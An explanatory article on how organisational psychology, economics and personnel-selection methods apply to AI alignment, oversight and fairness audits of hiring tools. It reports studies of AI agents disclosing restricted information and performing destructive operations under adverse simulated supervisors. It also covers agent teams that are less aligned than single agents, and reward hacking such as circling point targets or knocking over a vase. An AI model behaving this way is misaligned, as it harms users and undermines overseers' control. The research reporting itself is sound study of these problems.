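# Organisational psychology applied to AI oversight, alignment and fairness auditing

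## What organisational psychology is and how it has been applied to AI

Organisational psychology is the scientific study of how people behave at work. It includes the study of how employers select staff, what motivates people, how they make judgements, how teams function and how a workplace's culture forms. American practitioners call the field industrial-organisational psychology, and British ones call it occupational psychology. Over roughly the past decade, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used it to understand the people who build, check and govern AI systems. More recently, some have applied it to the systems themselves, comparing an AI system to an employee or a group of systems to a firm.

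### The field and its neighbours

The field's main professional body is the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). SIOP's *Industrial-Organizational Psychology* (2018), an introductory textbook chapter, divides the field into two halves. Industrial psychologists analyse what a job involves, then design ways to recruit, select, train and appraise the people who do it. The organisational half covers motivation, attitudes to work, leadership and teams.

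Much of organisational psychology is measurement, including the assessment of job applicants. In an unstructured interview, each applicant may face different questions, so the employer can't properly compare their answers. Interviews with a fixed list of job-related questions and a scoring system predict performance much better, yet many employers still prefer unstructured ones. Organisational psychologists also study what employees do outside their formal duties, including counterproductive work behaviour, which ranges from rudeness to theft and sabotage. SIOP links such behaviour to job dissatisfaction, and AI researchers have since taken up the concept.

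Researchers in three neighbouring fields study the same workplaces. According to Scott's *Reflections on a Half-Century of Organizational Sociology* (2004), organisational sociologists have mostly asked why organisations have the structures they have and how those structures affect performance, power and inequality. Organisational economists apply economic reasoning to the design and performance of firms. Gibbons and Roberts, in *Organizational Economics*, trace the modern field to a group of contributions from the 1970s. A central idea is the principal-agent relation, in which one party delegates a task to another who usually knows more about the work and may want something different. Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of interactions between people and the other elements of a system, as defined in the International Ergonomics Association's *Core Competencies in Human Factors and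 Ergonomics* (2021).

Suppose hospital staff stop checking an AI tool's recommendations. A human factors specialist would look at the screen, the alarms and the time available for each case. An economist would ask what the hospital pays its staff for and how much of their checking it can observe. A sociologist might ask why hospitals everywhere have adopted the same review procedure, regardless of whether it works. An organisational psychologist would ask about workload, team habits and how staff who raised doubts in the past were treated.

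Writers on AI draw on all four fields and often do not separate them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) traces its central idea to social psychology, a sociologist's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and economic models of organisational failure. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is presented as a study of organisational behaviour but begins with principal-agent theory, which comes from economics. This mixing is understandable because the fields grew up together, and Scott calls organisational sociology "hopelessly entangled" with the wider study of organisations. But an idea's origin still matters because it can affect how easily the idea applies to machines. Economic models typically assume a worker with interests of their own, and many psychological explanations assume feelings, such as resentment at unfair treatment. An account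 of how a division of labour splits up information assumes neither, so it may apply to machines with less adjustment.

### Alignment, oversight, audits and governance

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and stays within the limits that its developers or users intend. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game. The developers rewarded the system for points, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race.

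Oversight means checking an AI system's behaviour or outputs, with the power to correct them. An official who reviews an automated refusal on appeal, and can reverse it, is exercising oversight. The European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST both rely on the idea. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, however, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that regulators and researchers often fail to distinguish oversight from control. Drawing partly on research about company boards, they reserve "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for work done afterwards or at the level of policy to detect failures, repair them or change incentives. They also insist that oversight requires understanding, so a reviewer who cannot recognise a failure is not exercising oversight.

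A fairness audit is a structured check of whether an AI system treats groups of people differently in ways that law or policy forbids. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law in the United States to require such audits of automated hiring tools, covers race, ethnicity and sex. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recalls in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025) that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

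Responsible-AI governance covers the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to try to prevent harm from its AI systems. For example, in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University singled out the US health-care provider Kaiser Permanente for cataloguing its AI, working out how to monitor it and creating the post of chief AI officer.

### Forms of transfer

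Transfer means using a concept, finding or method from research on human organisations to explain or improve something about AI. In a direct application, the subjects are still people. Melissa Valentine, who studies organisations at Stanford University, described a project team whose data scientists worked closely with users but had less authority than their colleagues. The data scientists had to compromise on analytic practices they thought important. The psychology of status applies here without adaptation because the data scientists are employees.

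Some research applies organisational psychology to AI by analogy, treating an AI system as the worker. Luo and colleagues built a simulated workplace to test whether AI agents misbehave under the conditions that make people misbehave. The agents were language models with tools and memory that carry out tasks over many steps. Each had a supervisor (a simulated user), colleagues (other agents) and a long-term memory of past dealings, and each of these influences could be positive, neutral or negative. The researchers ran 210 tasks under 16 combinations of these influences on six models.

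A whole organisation can also be compared to an AI agent team, in which several agents with different roles work towards a common goal. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same software job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager agent and eight coder agents, then looked for the loss of responsibility that psychologists have observed in human groups.

Researchers can borrow measurement methods without claiming that a machine resembles a worker. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research told the National Academies audience that some risks of AI systems are hard to measure concretely without techniques from the social sciences. She drew on ideas such as content validity (whether a measure covers the parts of the concept it is meant to capture) and convergent validity (whether different measures of the same thing agree). A company that calls its chatbot fair based on one test would struggle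 to show either kind of validity.

Some studies combine an analogy with a borrowed measure. Luo and colleagues scored their agents with categories from the Counterproductive Work Behavior Checklist, a five-part instrument that psychologists developed for employees. They redefined theft as unauthorised disclosure of information, sabotage as destructive operations on digital resources, and production deviance (slow, wrong or careless work) as deficient completion of the task. They dropped withdrawal, because absence and lateness apply only to a person with working hours, and left abuse of colleagues outside their scope. After these changes, evidence that the checklist works on employees is weak support for the new version, so they had to check the scores, which a language model assigned, against separate human judgements.

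### Three tests of a transfer

The value of transferring a finding about people to AI depends on whether the finding predicts what happens with AI, whether the same mechanism is at work, and whether the remedy that helps people also helps with AI. A transfer can pass one of these tests and fail the others, as *Workerville* illustrates.

When Luo and colleagues replaced a supportive supervisor with an adverse one, the rate of unauthorised disclosure rose by 46.8 percentage points, and it rose in all six models. Studies of employees also associate abusive supervision with misconduct, so the direction of the effect is what organisational psychology would predict. But besides treating the agent badly, the adverse supervisor pressed it to act before approval, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. An agent that simply followed instructions would produce much the same rise,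 without anything resembling a reaction to abuse. Disclosure rose from 16.5% of cases with no adverse influence to 60.1% with two, but fell to 50.3% with all three, a drop that Luo and colleagues explain only tentatively.

Psychologists explain counterproductive behaviour in people through felt injustice, envy and the wish to retaliate. Luo and colleagues say the mechanism is different in current AI agents. They say these agents have none of those motives in the human sense and respond instead to instructions, messages and retrieved memories.

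The remedies suggested by research on people fared worst in the simulation. Among people, support from coworkers can soften the effect of a bad boss. In the simulation, protective peers cut disclosure under an adverse supervisor by 6.3 points and destructive operations by 8.8, though not in every model, and they made no reliable difference to poor-quality work. When agents' memory held hostile or reckless precedents, giving them both a supportive supervisor and protective peers, as the human research would suggest, raised the overall rate of harmful behaviour by 14.5 points, again in all six models.

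That need not always be the case. In Srinivasan and colleagues' agent teams, naming one agent as safety lead and writing down the safety requirements brought behaviour close to that of a single agent on most tests. In direct applications, the psychological mechanisms are more likely to carry over because the subjects are human, but this isn't guaranteed. Findings about factory inspectors, for example, may not hold for an engineer who has to review thousands of lines of machine-written code in an afternoon.

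### A short history

Alignment researchers were citing management papers well before anyone ran such experiments. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a mathematical treatment of how a robot could learn what a person wants, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues cited the principal-agent literature and Steven Kerr's 1975 article on misdirected rewards. They also argued that employees have desires of their own, whereas misalignment in AI arises only because the human knows the true objective and the robot does not. Two years later, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared an AI system's reward to a contract that cannot cover every case, and argued that gaps are routine in both.

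From 2019, a separate line of research used interviews with staff who worked on fairness and responsible AI inside companies to study the obstacles they faced there.

In June 2024, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a series of workshops on human and organisational factors in AI risk management, and published the proceedings in 2025. Tara Behrend, an organisational psychologist at Michigan State University, gave the keynote on June 26. She said that incentives and social structures can upset predictions about what a technology will do. She described students in an AI-based surgical training course who performed unnaturally because they were afraid the system would record their mistakes, which made the training less effective. She also cited a study in which a team collaborated less well after adopting the voice assistant Alexa.

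Other speakers gave similar examples. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls, which left staff with one difficult call after another and raised their stress. She also warned that rewarding employees for being accident-free may teach them not to report accidents. Valentine described research in which automation left fewer people with the experience to know when to step in. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that fear of seeming incompetent or negative keeps employees from voicing safety concerns.

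The proceedings are a useful guide to direct applications, but they summarise what speakers said and give few details of the underlying studies. Most of the examples in Behrend's session concern people who use AI at work rather than those who build or audit it, so it remains an inference that findings from a call centre would apply to an AI company's safety team.

More analogies soon followed. Experiments on conformity among AI agents appeared in 2025. That December, *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposed that designers of AI agents learn from organisations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents, whose habits include a preoccupation with failure. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) treats agent teams as a laboratory for studying institutions. The designer of an agent team can, for instance, deny an agent access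 to a document, whereas anonymous peer review depends on reviewers obeying the instruction not to identify authors. Research on people also continued. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) applies a concept from organisational sociology to the choices companies make when they align a model, such as their guidelines for annotators and policies on refusing requests.

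*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared agent teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams did better on business goals and worse on the standards of conduct that developers had trained into the models. Several of the same researchers then investigated why, and published *Aligning AI Teams* that November.

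## Fairness measures taken from personnel selection

Psychologists have spent more than a century studying how to tell whether a hiring test works and whether it treats groups of applicants alike. An AI hiring tool, like an older test, turns information about an applicant into a score or a recommendation, so researchers can hold it to the same standards.

### How psychologists judge a hiring test

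Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores. If applicants take a test twice in a fortnight and rank in a completely different order, the scores mostly reflect chance. Psychologists express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, often the correlation between two sittings or between two raters. To check a language model's reliability, an auditor can submit the same application several times, or reword the instructions, and see how much the rating changes.

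Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using the scores for a particular purpose, such as predicting performance in a job. In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover three kinds of validity evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the Guidelines, quotes the definitions:

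- Criterion-related validity rests on data showing that scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of work behaviour. Sales figures could serve as the criterion for a salesperson.
- Content validity rests on data showing that the test represents important aspects of the job, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct validity rests on data showing that the test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job.

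Poor reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a test and a criterion cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

r(test, criterion) ≤ √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

A tool with a reliability of 0.49 therefore cannot correlate above 0.70 with job performance, even if the employer measures performance perfectly.

Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another. The term describes outcomes, so even a valid test can have adverse impact. In US law, where the usual term is disparate impact, an employer may be able to defend such a test with evidence of its validity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school education or a pass on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants,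 and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court did not require proof that the employer intended to discriminate.

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, a claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and consistent with business necessity, usually with validity evidence. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. According to SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures*, courts have referred to the Guidelines when assessing validity but decided cases on the statute.

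### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure of adverse impact is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Under the four-fifths rule in the Guidelines, federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact.

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the rule to Californian guidance of 1972 but found no official reason for the 80% figure. By one account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not run one, so the ratio served as a first screen. Federal officials, who had up to 80,000 investigations a year by 1978, also needed a first screen. In their published answers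 to questions about the Guidelines, the agencies called the rule a "rule of thumb" and said it was not a legal definition.

A fixed threshold ignores the number of applicants. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 0.70 and the employer fails. To check whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error:

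z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall rate, 0.27 (81 out of 300). The standard error is about 0.054, so z is 0.09 ÷ 0.054, or about 1.7, which is below the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. The gap could easily be due to chance, and selecting three more women would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

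Now suppose a much larger employer selects 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,250 of 5,000 women. The rates are 50% and 45%, and their ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule. But the standard error of the difference in rates is about 0.010, so z is about 5. If the employer's process treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur less than once in a million times. At the men's rate, the employer would have selected 250 more women.

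The Guidelines address both problems. A smaller difference in selection rates may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Software that checks only whether the ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8 leaves out these exceptions.

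A significance test can't replace the ratio either. If an employer selected 50% of 100,000 men and 49.5% of 100,000 women, z would be about 2.2 and the gap would be statistically significant, although the ratio is 0.99. An auditor needs both, because the ratio measures the size of a gap and z measures the strength of the evidence that it isn't due to chance.

Small groups are a growing problem because auditors increasingly examine traits such as race, sex and age in combination. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures often flag what is essentially noise in such groups, while rigid thresholds miss real disparities in larger ones. Ferrara's method uses a large-sample test for big groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. It also calculates the smallest disparity an auditor could detect in a group of a given size.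 With a dozen applicants, there may be too little data to pass or fail the tool.

### The retreat from the Guidelines

The US government is now withdrawing the Guidelines. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Hartz, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*). The Office of Legal Counsel then concluded, in its opinion of June 9, 2026, that the Guidelines are unconstitutional.

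The Office of Legal Counsel's central argument in the opinion is that nearly every hiring practice affects some group disproportionately, so employers who face liability for outcomes alone will start making decisions by race to avoid it. It cites the New Haven, Connecticut, fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others. The Office would limit liability to cases where the disparity points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that tests are job-related. It also objects to the burden of validation, counting 34 essential documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

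At the end of July, the federal government's personnel office, OPM (2026), dropped the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. On October 16, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), whose version covers private employers, sent the White House a final rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of that version. The rule's text was not yet public when National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) appeared later that month. The EEOC's agenda projected an effective date in January 2027.

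Rescission would not repeal Title VII. The opinion is the executive branch's legal position, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. New Jersey has rules on disparate impact that address automated hiring tools, and Illinois prohibits AI with a discriminatory effect in employment. SIOP's principles for validating selection procedures also remain in place. An employer who relies on an AI tool may therefore lose the official instructions for showing that the tool is job-related but still have to show this in court.

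### The audit framework of Landers and Behrend

Richard Landers, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and Tara Behrend, then at Purdue University, published a much broader approach in *American Psychologist* in 2023. Purdue University's *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* explains that their guidelines apply the standards psychologists and educational researchers use for measuring personal characteristics to AI used in areas such as hiring, college admissions, policing and health. The argument is that a system that predicts how someone will perform measures that person, whether it uses a questionnaire or a neural network, so its developer should have to produce the kind of evidence that a test publisher would.

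Landers and Behrend begin with three lenses on fairness, because people from different disciplines use the word differently. The first is individual attitudes, such as whether a rejected applicant feels fairly treated. The second is law, ethics and morality, and the third is the technical meaning a term has within a field. For instance, a psychologist may call a test biased if its scores predict performance differently for different groups, while a computer scientist may call a model biased if its selection rates differ between groups. An applicant may still resent a tool that is unbiased in both of these technical senses.

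The framework then lists 12 components of an audit, in three groups. The first covers the model itself, including its source data, design, features and outputs. The second covers what people understand about the model, including the employers who use it, the applicants it affects and outside observers. The third, which applies throughout, covers cultural context, respect for persons and the quality of the research behind the developer's claims. For example, if a vendor reports that its tool predicts performance, an auditor would ask who took part in the study, how the vendor measured performance and whether the result held in a new sample.

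This audit is more demanding than calculating selection rates, and harder to standardise. It has no single pass mark, so much depends on the auditor's competence. NZ Skeptics' *Who is watching the artificial intelligence?* (2023) suggests that AI auditors would need some form of certification. It also quotes Landers and Behrend's warning that systems built within one discipline are "incomplete at best and destructive at worst".

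Two differences between AI tools and conventional tests make the standards harder to apply. First, a test publisher normally names the trait it intends to measure, whereas a language model's hiring recommendation may combine many qualities that nobody has defined. Second, a publisher can keep a test unchanged for years, but a vendor may replace the model behind a hiring tool within months, and evidence about the old version may not hold for the new one.

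### The case against borrowing the rule

Many developers of fairness software took only the ratio and its threshold. In an earlier version of the paper on the four-fifths rule, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) call this "epistemic trespassing", meaning that experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence. They distinguish the law of disparate impact from a court's finding that someone has violated it, and both from the "disparate impact" metric in machine-learning papers, which does not establish a violation.

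The four-fifths rule changed when machine-learning researchers adopted it. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, US federal enforcement agencies would generally regard a ratio below 0.8 in an employment decision as evidence of adverse impact. Machine-learning researchers turned the low ratio into a definition of disparate impact, then extended it from hiring to any favourable outcome and from racial, ethnic and sex groups to any division of people in two. They also used the majority group as the basis for comparison instead of the group with the highest rate, which can reverse the result. If an employer selects 30% of the majority and 50% of a minority, the original ratio is 0.60, which falls below the threshold, while the machine-learning ratio is 1.67 and does not.

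The result also depends on whether an analyst counts selections or rejections. In the small-employer example above, the rejection rates are 70% for men and 79% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.89, which would pass, although the ratio of selection rates for the same decisions fails.

Legal analysis requires judgment as well as formulas. For example, in a dispute over the hiring of women as firefighters in Brooklyn, a court might compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and one federal court held that meeting the rule was not a sufficient defence.

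Watkins and Chen then examined fairness toolkits, the software packages that developers use to check their models. Developers had downloaded the open-source toolkits in the survey at least 600,000 times by February 2022. Most of the toolkits suggested an 80% threshold, and the makers of one, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as false positive rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn offered no threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who had looked for one there and, finding none, copied the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit.

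Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, agree that the four-fifths rule is not a legal test of discrimination, and add that it will often flag harmless practices and miss ones that deserve scrutiny. They also warn that developers who optimise a model to meet such a measure may game it. But they still see a role for comparing selection rates, alongside other information available while a model is being developed.

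This seems the better position. The objections to the name and the threshold are convincing, but a disparate-impact case begins with a comparison of outcomes, so auditors can hardly do without one. The critique is also much weaker against Landers and Behrend, who adopt the professional setting as well as the measure.

### Changing the name on an application

Even a large and significant gap in selection rates may reflect either bias in the tool or differences in qualifications between the groups of applicants. A correspondence experiment separates these explanations. Researchers prepare applications that are identical except for details that signal race or gender, then compare the responses. Social scientists have used the method on human decision-makers for at least fifty years.

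In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used both approaches on the same set of real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applications that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave each model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked it for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

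The first impact ratios were for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When only a score of 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones, and women did better than men. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants did better, and men and women were nearly level. With a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly level on both race and gender. Several of these estimates were imprecise, but the example shows that an employer's choice of cut-off can change which group appears to be at a disadvantage.

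For the experiment, the researchers made eight versions of every application, changing names, pronouns and other signals to represent four racial groups and two genders. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated female candidates moderately higher than otherwise identical male ones. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above White ones, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. The differences were roughly 0.2 standard deviations or less. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, supplied only the résumé, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

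Because only the signals of race and gender changed, differences in qualifications can't explain these gaps. Some other studies have found similar disparities and others have found the opposite, so an employer would need to test its own model on its own task. The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for the far more capable models now in use.

The method can also miss discrimination. A tool that deletes names and pronouns before rating an application would pass perfectly, because the model would receive identical text for every version. It could still mark applicants down for a college or neighbourhood associated with one group, even if neither was relevant to the job. For that reason, Gaebler and colleagues describe the experiment as a conservative measure of disparate impact. An auditor who also calculates impact ratios is more likely to notice the problem.

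### What validity evidence adds

A lottery would pass both kinds of audit, because over many applicants it would select every group at the same rate, and changing a name would make no difference. But selection would be unrelated to who could do the job. Gaebler and colleagues did not set out to test whether their models' ratings reflected applicants' qualifications. On informal inspection, the top-rated applicants tended to have more experience and more polished answers, but this is much weaker evidence than a validity study would give.

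In a criterion-related study, the employer would score applicants, hire some of them without using the scores, and later compare the scores with measured performance. It could also check whether the same score predicted the same performance in each group. If the tool predicts performance well but has an impact ratio of 0.70, the next step is to look for an equally good alternative with less adverse impact. If the tool doesn't predict performance, the employer has no good reason to keep it, even if its ratio is 0.95.

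Auditors can also examine how a model reaches its decisions. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, adapted a method psychologists developed to study human judgement. They estimated how much weight a model gave each piece of information in a set of cases, did the same for an organisation's past decisions, and measured how similar the two sets of weights were. Their cases came from a court and a bank, but the problem they found would also apply to hiring.

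On 600 credit cases, half of which the bank had rated good, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. Despite this difference, the two models were similarly accurate, matching the bank's ratings in 52.5% and 48.3% of cases respectively. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so neither model was a useful guide to the bank's ratings.

Closer agreement with the bank would not necessarily have been better. In its past decisions, foreign-worker status had a relative weight of 0.13, and a category combining sex and marital status had 0.16, about the same as housing or property. A model that matched those decisions could reproduce any discrimination in them. So could a hiring tool validated against a company's past hiring decisions. Later job performance is a better criterion, but if it is measured by supervisors' ratings, the auditor has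 to check those for bias too.

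## Rewards and reporting lines applied to AI systems

Employers decide what to reward and who reports to whom. Similarly, developers train an AI system with a numerical reward, and the companies that use it may place it under a particular manager. Researchers have applied work on human organisations to both decisions, starting with a management article about rewards that backfire.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

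*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), Steven Kerr's update of his 1975 article, describes a large American insurer that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The insurer judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained about underpayments but often kept quiet about overpayments, and writing to a doctor for clarification would have slowed claims that the company wanted to settle within two days. New staff soon learned the office rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

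The insurer's pay rises also produced attendance rather than the performance the company hoped for. Outstanding employees received 5%, ordinary ones 4% and grossly negligent ones 3%, so hard work earned very little extra. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole 4% or 5%.

Kerr also cites Broward County, Florida, which paid court-appointed psychiatrists $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. In 1993, 570 of 598 completed cases ended in a verdict of incapacity. The higher fee may have influenced these verdicts, but Kerr offers no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee, and most of the cases that reached a hearing may have been clear-cut.

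Kerr gives four reasons why such systems are common. Managers like simple, numerical standards, and they overlook work that is hard to see. Some privately want the behaviour they condemn, and others put fairness ahead of efficiency. Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Kerr recalls adding data to the original paper as part of a compromise with reviewers who disliked its tone.

Later writers raised two objections. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that organisations often have to serve contradictory goals, so a reward system that looks foolish may be a sensible compromise. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter on management control, complains that Kerr's followers in accounting research increasingly reduced the reward system to incentive pay and stopped examining the other ways companies influence behaviour.

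### Jobs with several tasks

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides a mathematical counterpart to Kerr's point about work that is hard to see. Among other things, it aims to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff who would respond strongly to incentive pay.

A small example shows the logic. Suppose a worker has 10 units of effort to divide between two tasks. The employer can measure the first, which is worth 1 per unit of effort, but not the second, which is worth 3. If the worker puts m units into the measured task, the employer receives:

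value = m + 3(10 − m) = 30 − 2m

On a fixed wage, a worker with no reason to favour either task might split the effort evenly, which yields 20. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, the worker has a reason to move all 10 units there, and the yield falls to 10 even though the employer pays more.

Smaller bonuses do less harm. Suppose the worker likes variety, so moving away from an even split lowers their payoff by (k/2)(m − 5)², where k is the strength of the preference. With a bonus of b per unit, the worker chooses m = 5 + b/k and the employer receives 20 − 2b/k, up to the point where all the effort has moved to the first task. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the employer can measure the first task perfectly and wants it done.

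This result depends on the assumptions that total effort is fixed and that the tasks compete for it. If a bonus made the worker put 25 units into the measured task, the employer would receive 25 instead of 20 and might come out ahead after paying the bonus. A bonus would also do less harm if work on one task made the other easier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a teacher whose pay depends on students' standardised test scores. The teacher may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Baker and colleagues described a repair shop that paid mechanics for each completed repair. The shop could count repairs much more easily than it could judge diagnoses, so mechanics had a reason to mislead customers about what their cars needed.

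### From pay to reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores what the system does, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to raise its score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose 2016 paper cited Kerr, repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner. If the developer rewards it for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Kerr's insurer made the same mistake when it counted complaints.

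Kerr would tell a manager to find out which behaviour the current system rewards and then change the system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot play a game and both receive the human's actual reward. An employer can't easily arrange this with an employee. Only the human knows at the start what the reward is. The robot gains nothing by raising a substitute score, so it has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

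In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples are together worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began by treating every value of θ as equally likely would infer only that θ is above 0.5, so it would use the average, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot infers that the human is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

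However, the game avoids Kerr's problem only by assuming that the robot already pursues the human's true reward. A developer who has to train a system on a limited set of human ratings is still rewarding what people happened to measure.

Two years later, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the multitask model to that difficulty. A developer who tells a robot to fetch coffee thinks of this as one task, but the robot has two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for a quick journey without speeding or crashing, but can hardly measure how well it accommodates other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield follow Holmstrom and Milgrom in suggesting that the developer reward speed less strongly than is possible, and in some cases leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

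This works best where the tasks compete, as when a car must either push into a gap or let someone else in. In other cases the system has no incentive to avoid damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, although going around would barely slow it down. A human mover paid per box would walk around the vase, because law and custom fill the gaps in her contract, and she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

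They concluded that developers would need to build systems that can consult outside norms in a similar way. Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from human writing and could readily explain why a mover should avoid the vase, but they may not act on that knowledge when it conflicts with their task.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also considered the economists' remedy of selling the firm to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of its decisions. For an AI system that tags photographs on a social network, this might mean adding measures of advertising revenue, staff recruitment and bad publicity to its reward. The broader reward would penalise more kinds of mistake, but each added measure would be imperfect, and the system could learn to exploit it.

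*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a recent commercial episode that resembles the multitask problem. The performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, declined on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort level to medium. The changes were meant to speed up responses and use fewer tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A company can measure speed and token use exactly, but it can't easily measure the quality of work on a difficult engineering task.

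Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret the changes as raising the provider's profits, though many users also want quick answers. Either way, the company chose the trade-off, whereas in the boat-racing game described earlier, the system found a way to score points without finishing the race.

### Does an AI system have interests of its own?

Principal-agent theory normally assumes that the agent has desires of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected this assumption for AI, as does LaCroix (2026) in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, who argues that the difference changes what can go wrong. A badly specified objective can be enough to cause a failure with an AI system, whereas a conflict of interest alone is not enough in the idealised economic model, because an employer with full information can write a contract that brings even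 a selfish employee into line.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield anticipated part of this objection. They call a system "weakly strategic" if it acts on a stated reward that differs from what people want. The developer and the system then work against each other to some degree, as an employer and employee might, although the system had no desires before its training.

Phelps and Ranson (2023) argue in *Of Models and Tin Men* that a language model, much like a new employee, comes to its users with its preferences already formed. A company trains the model using the judgements of a small group of people, then releases it to millions of users with other values.

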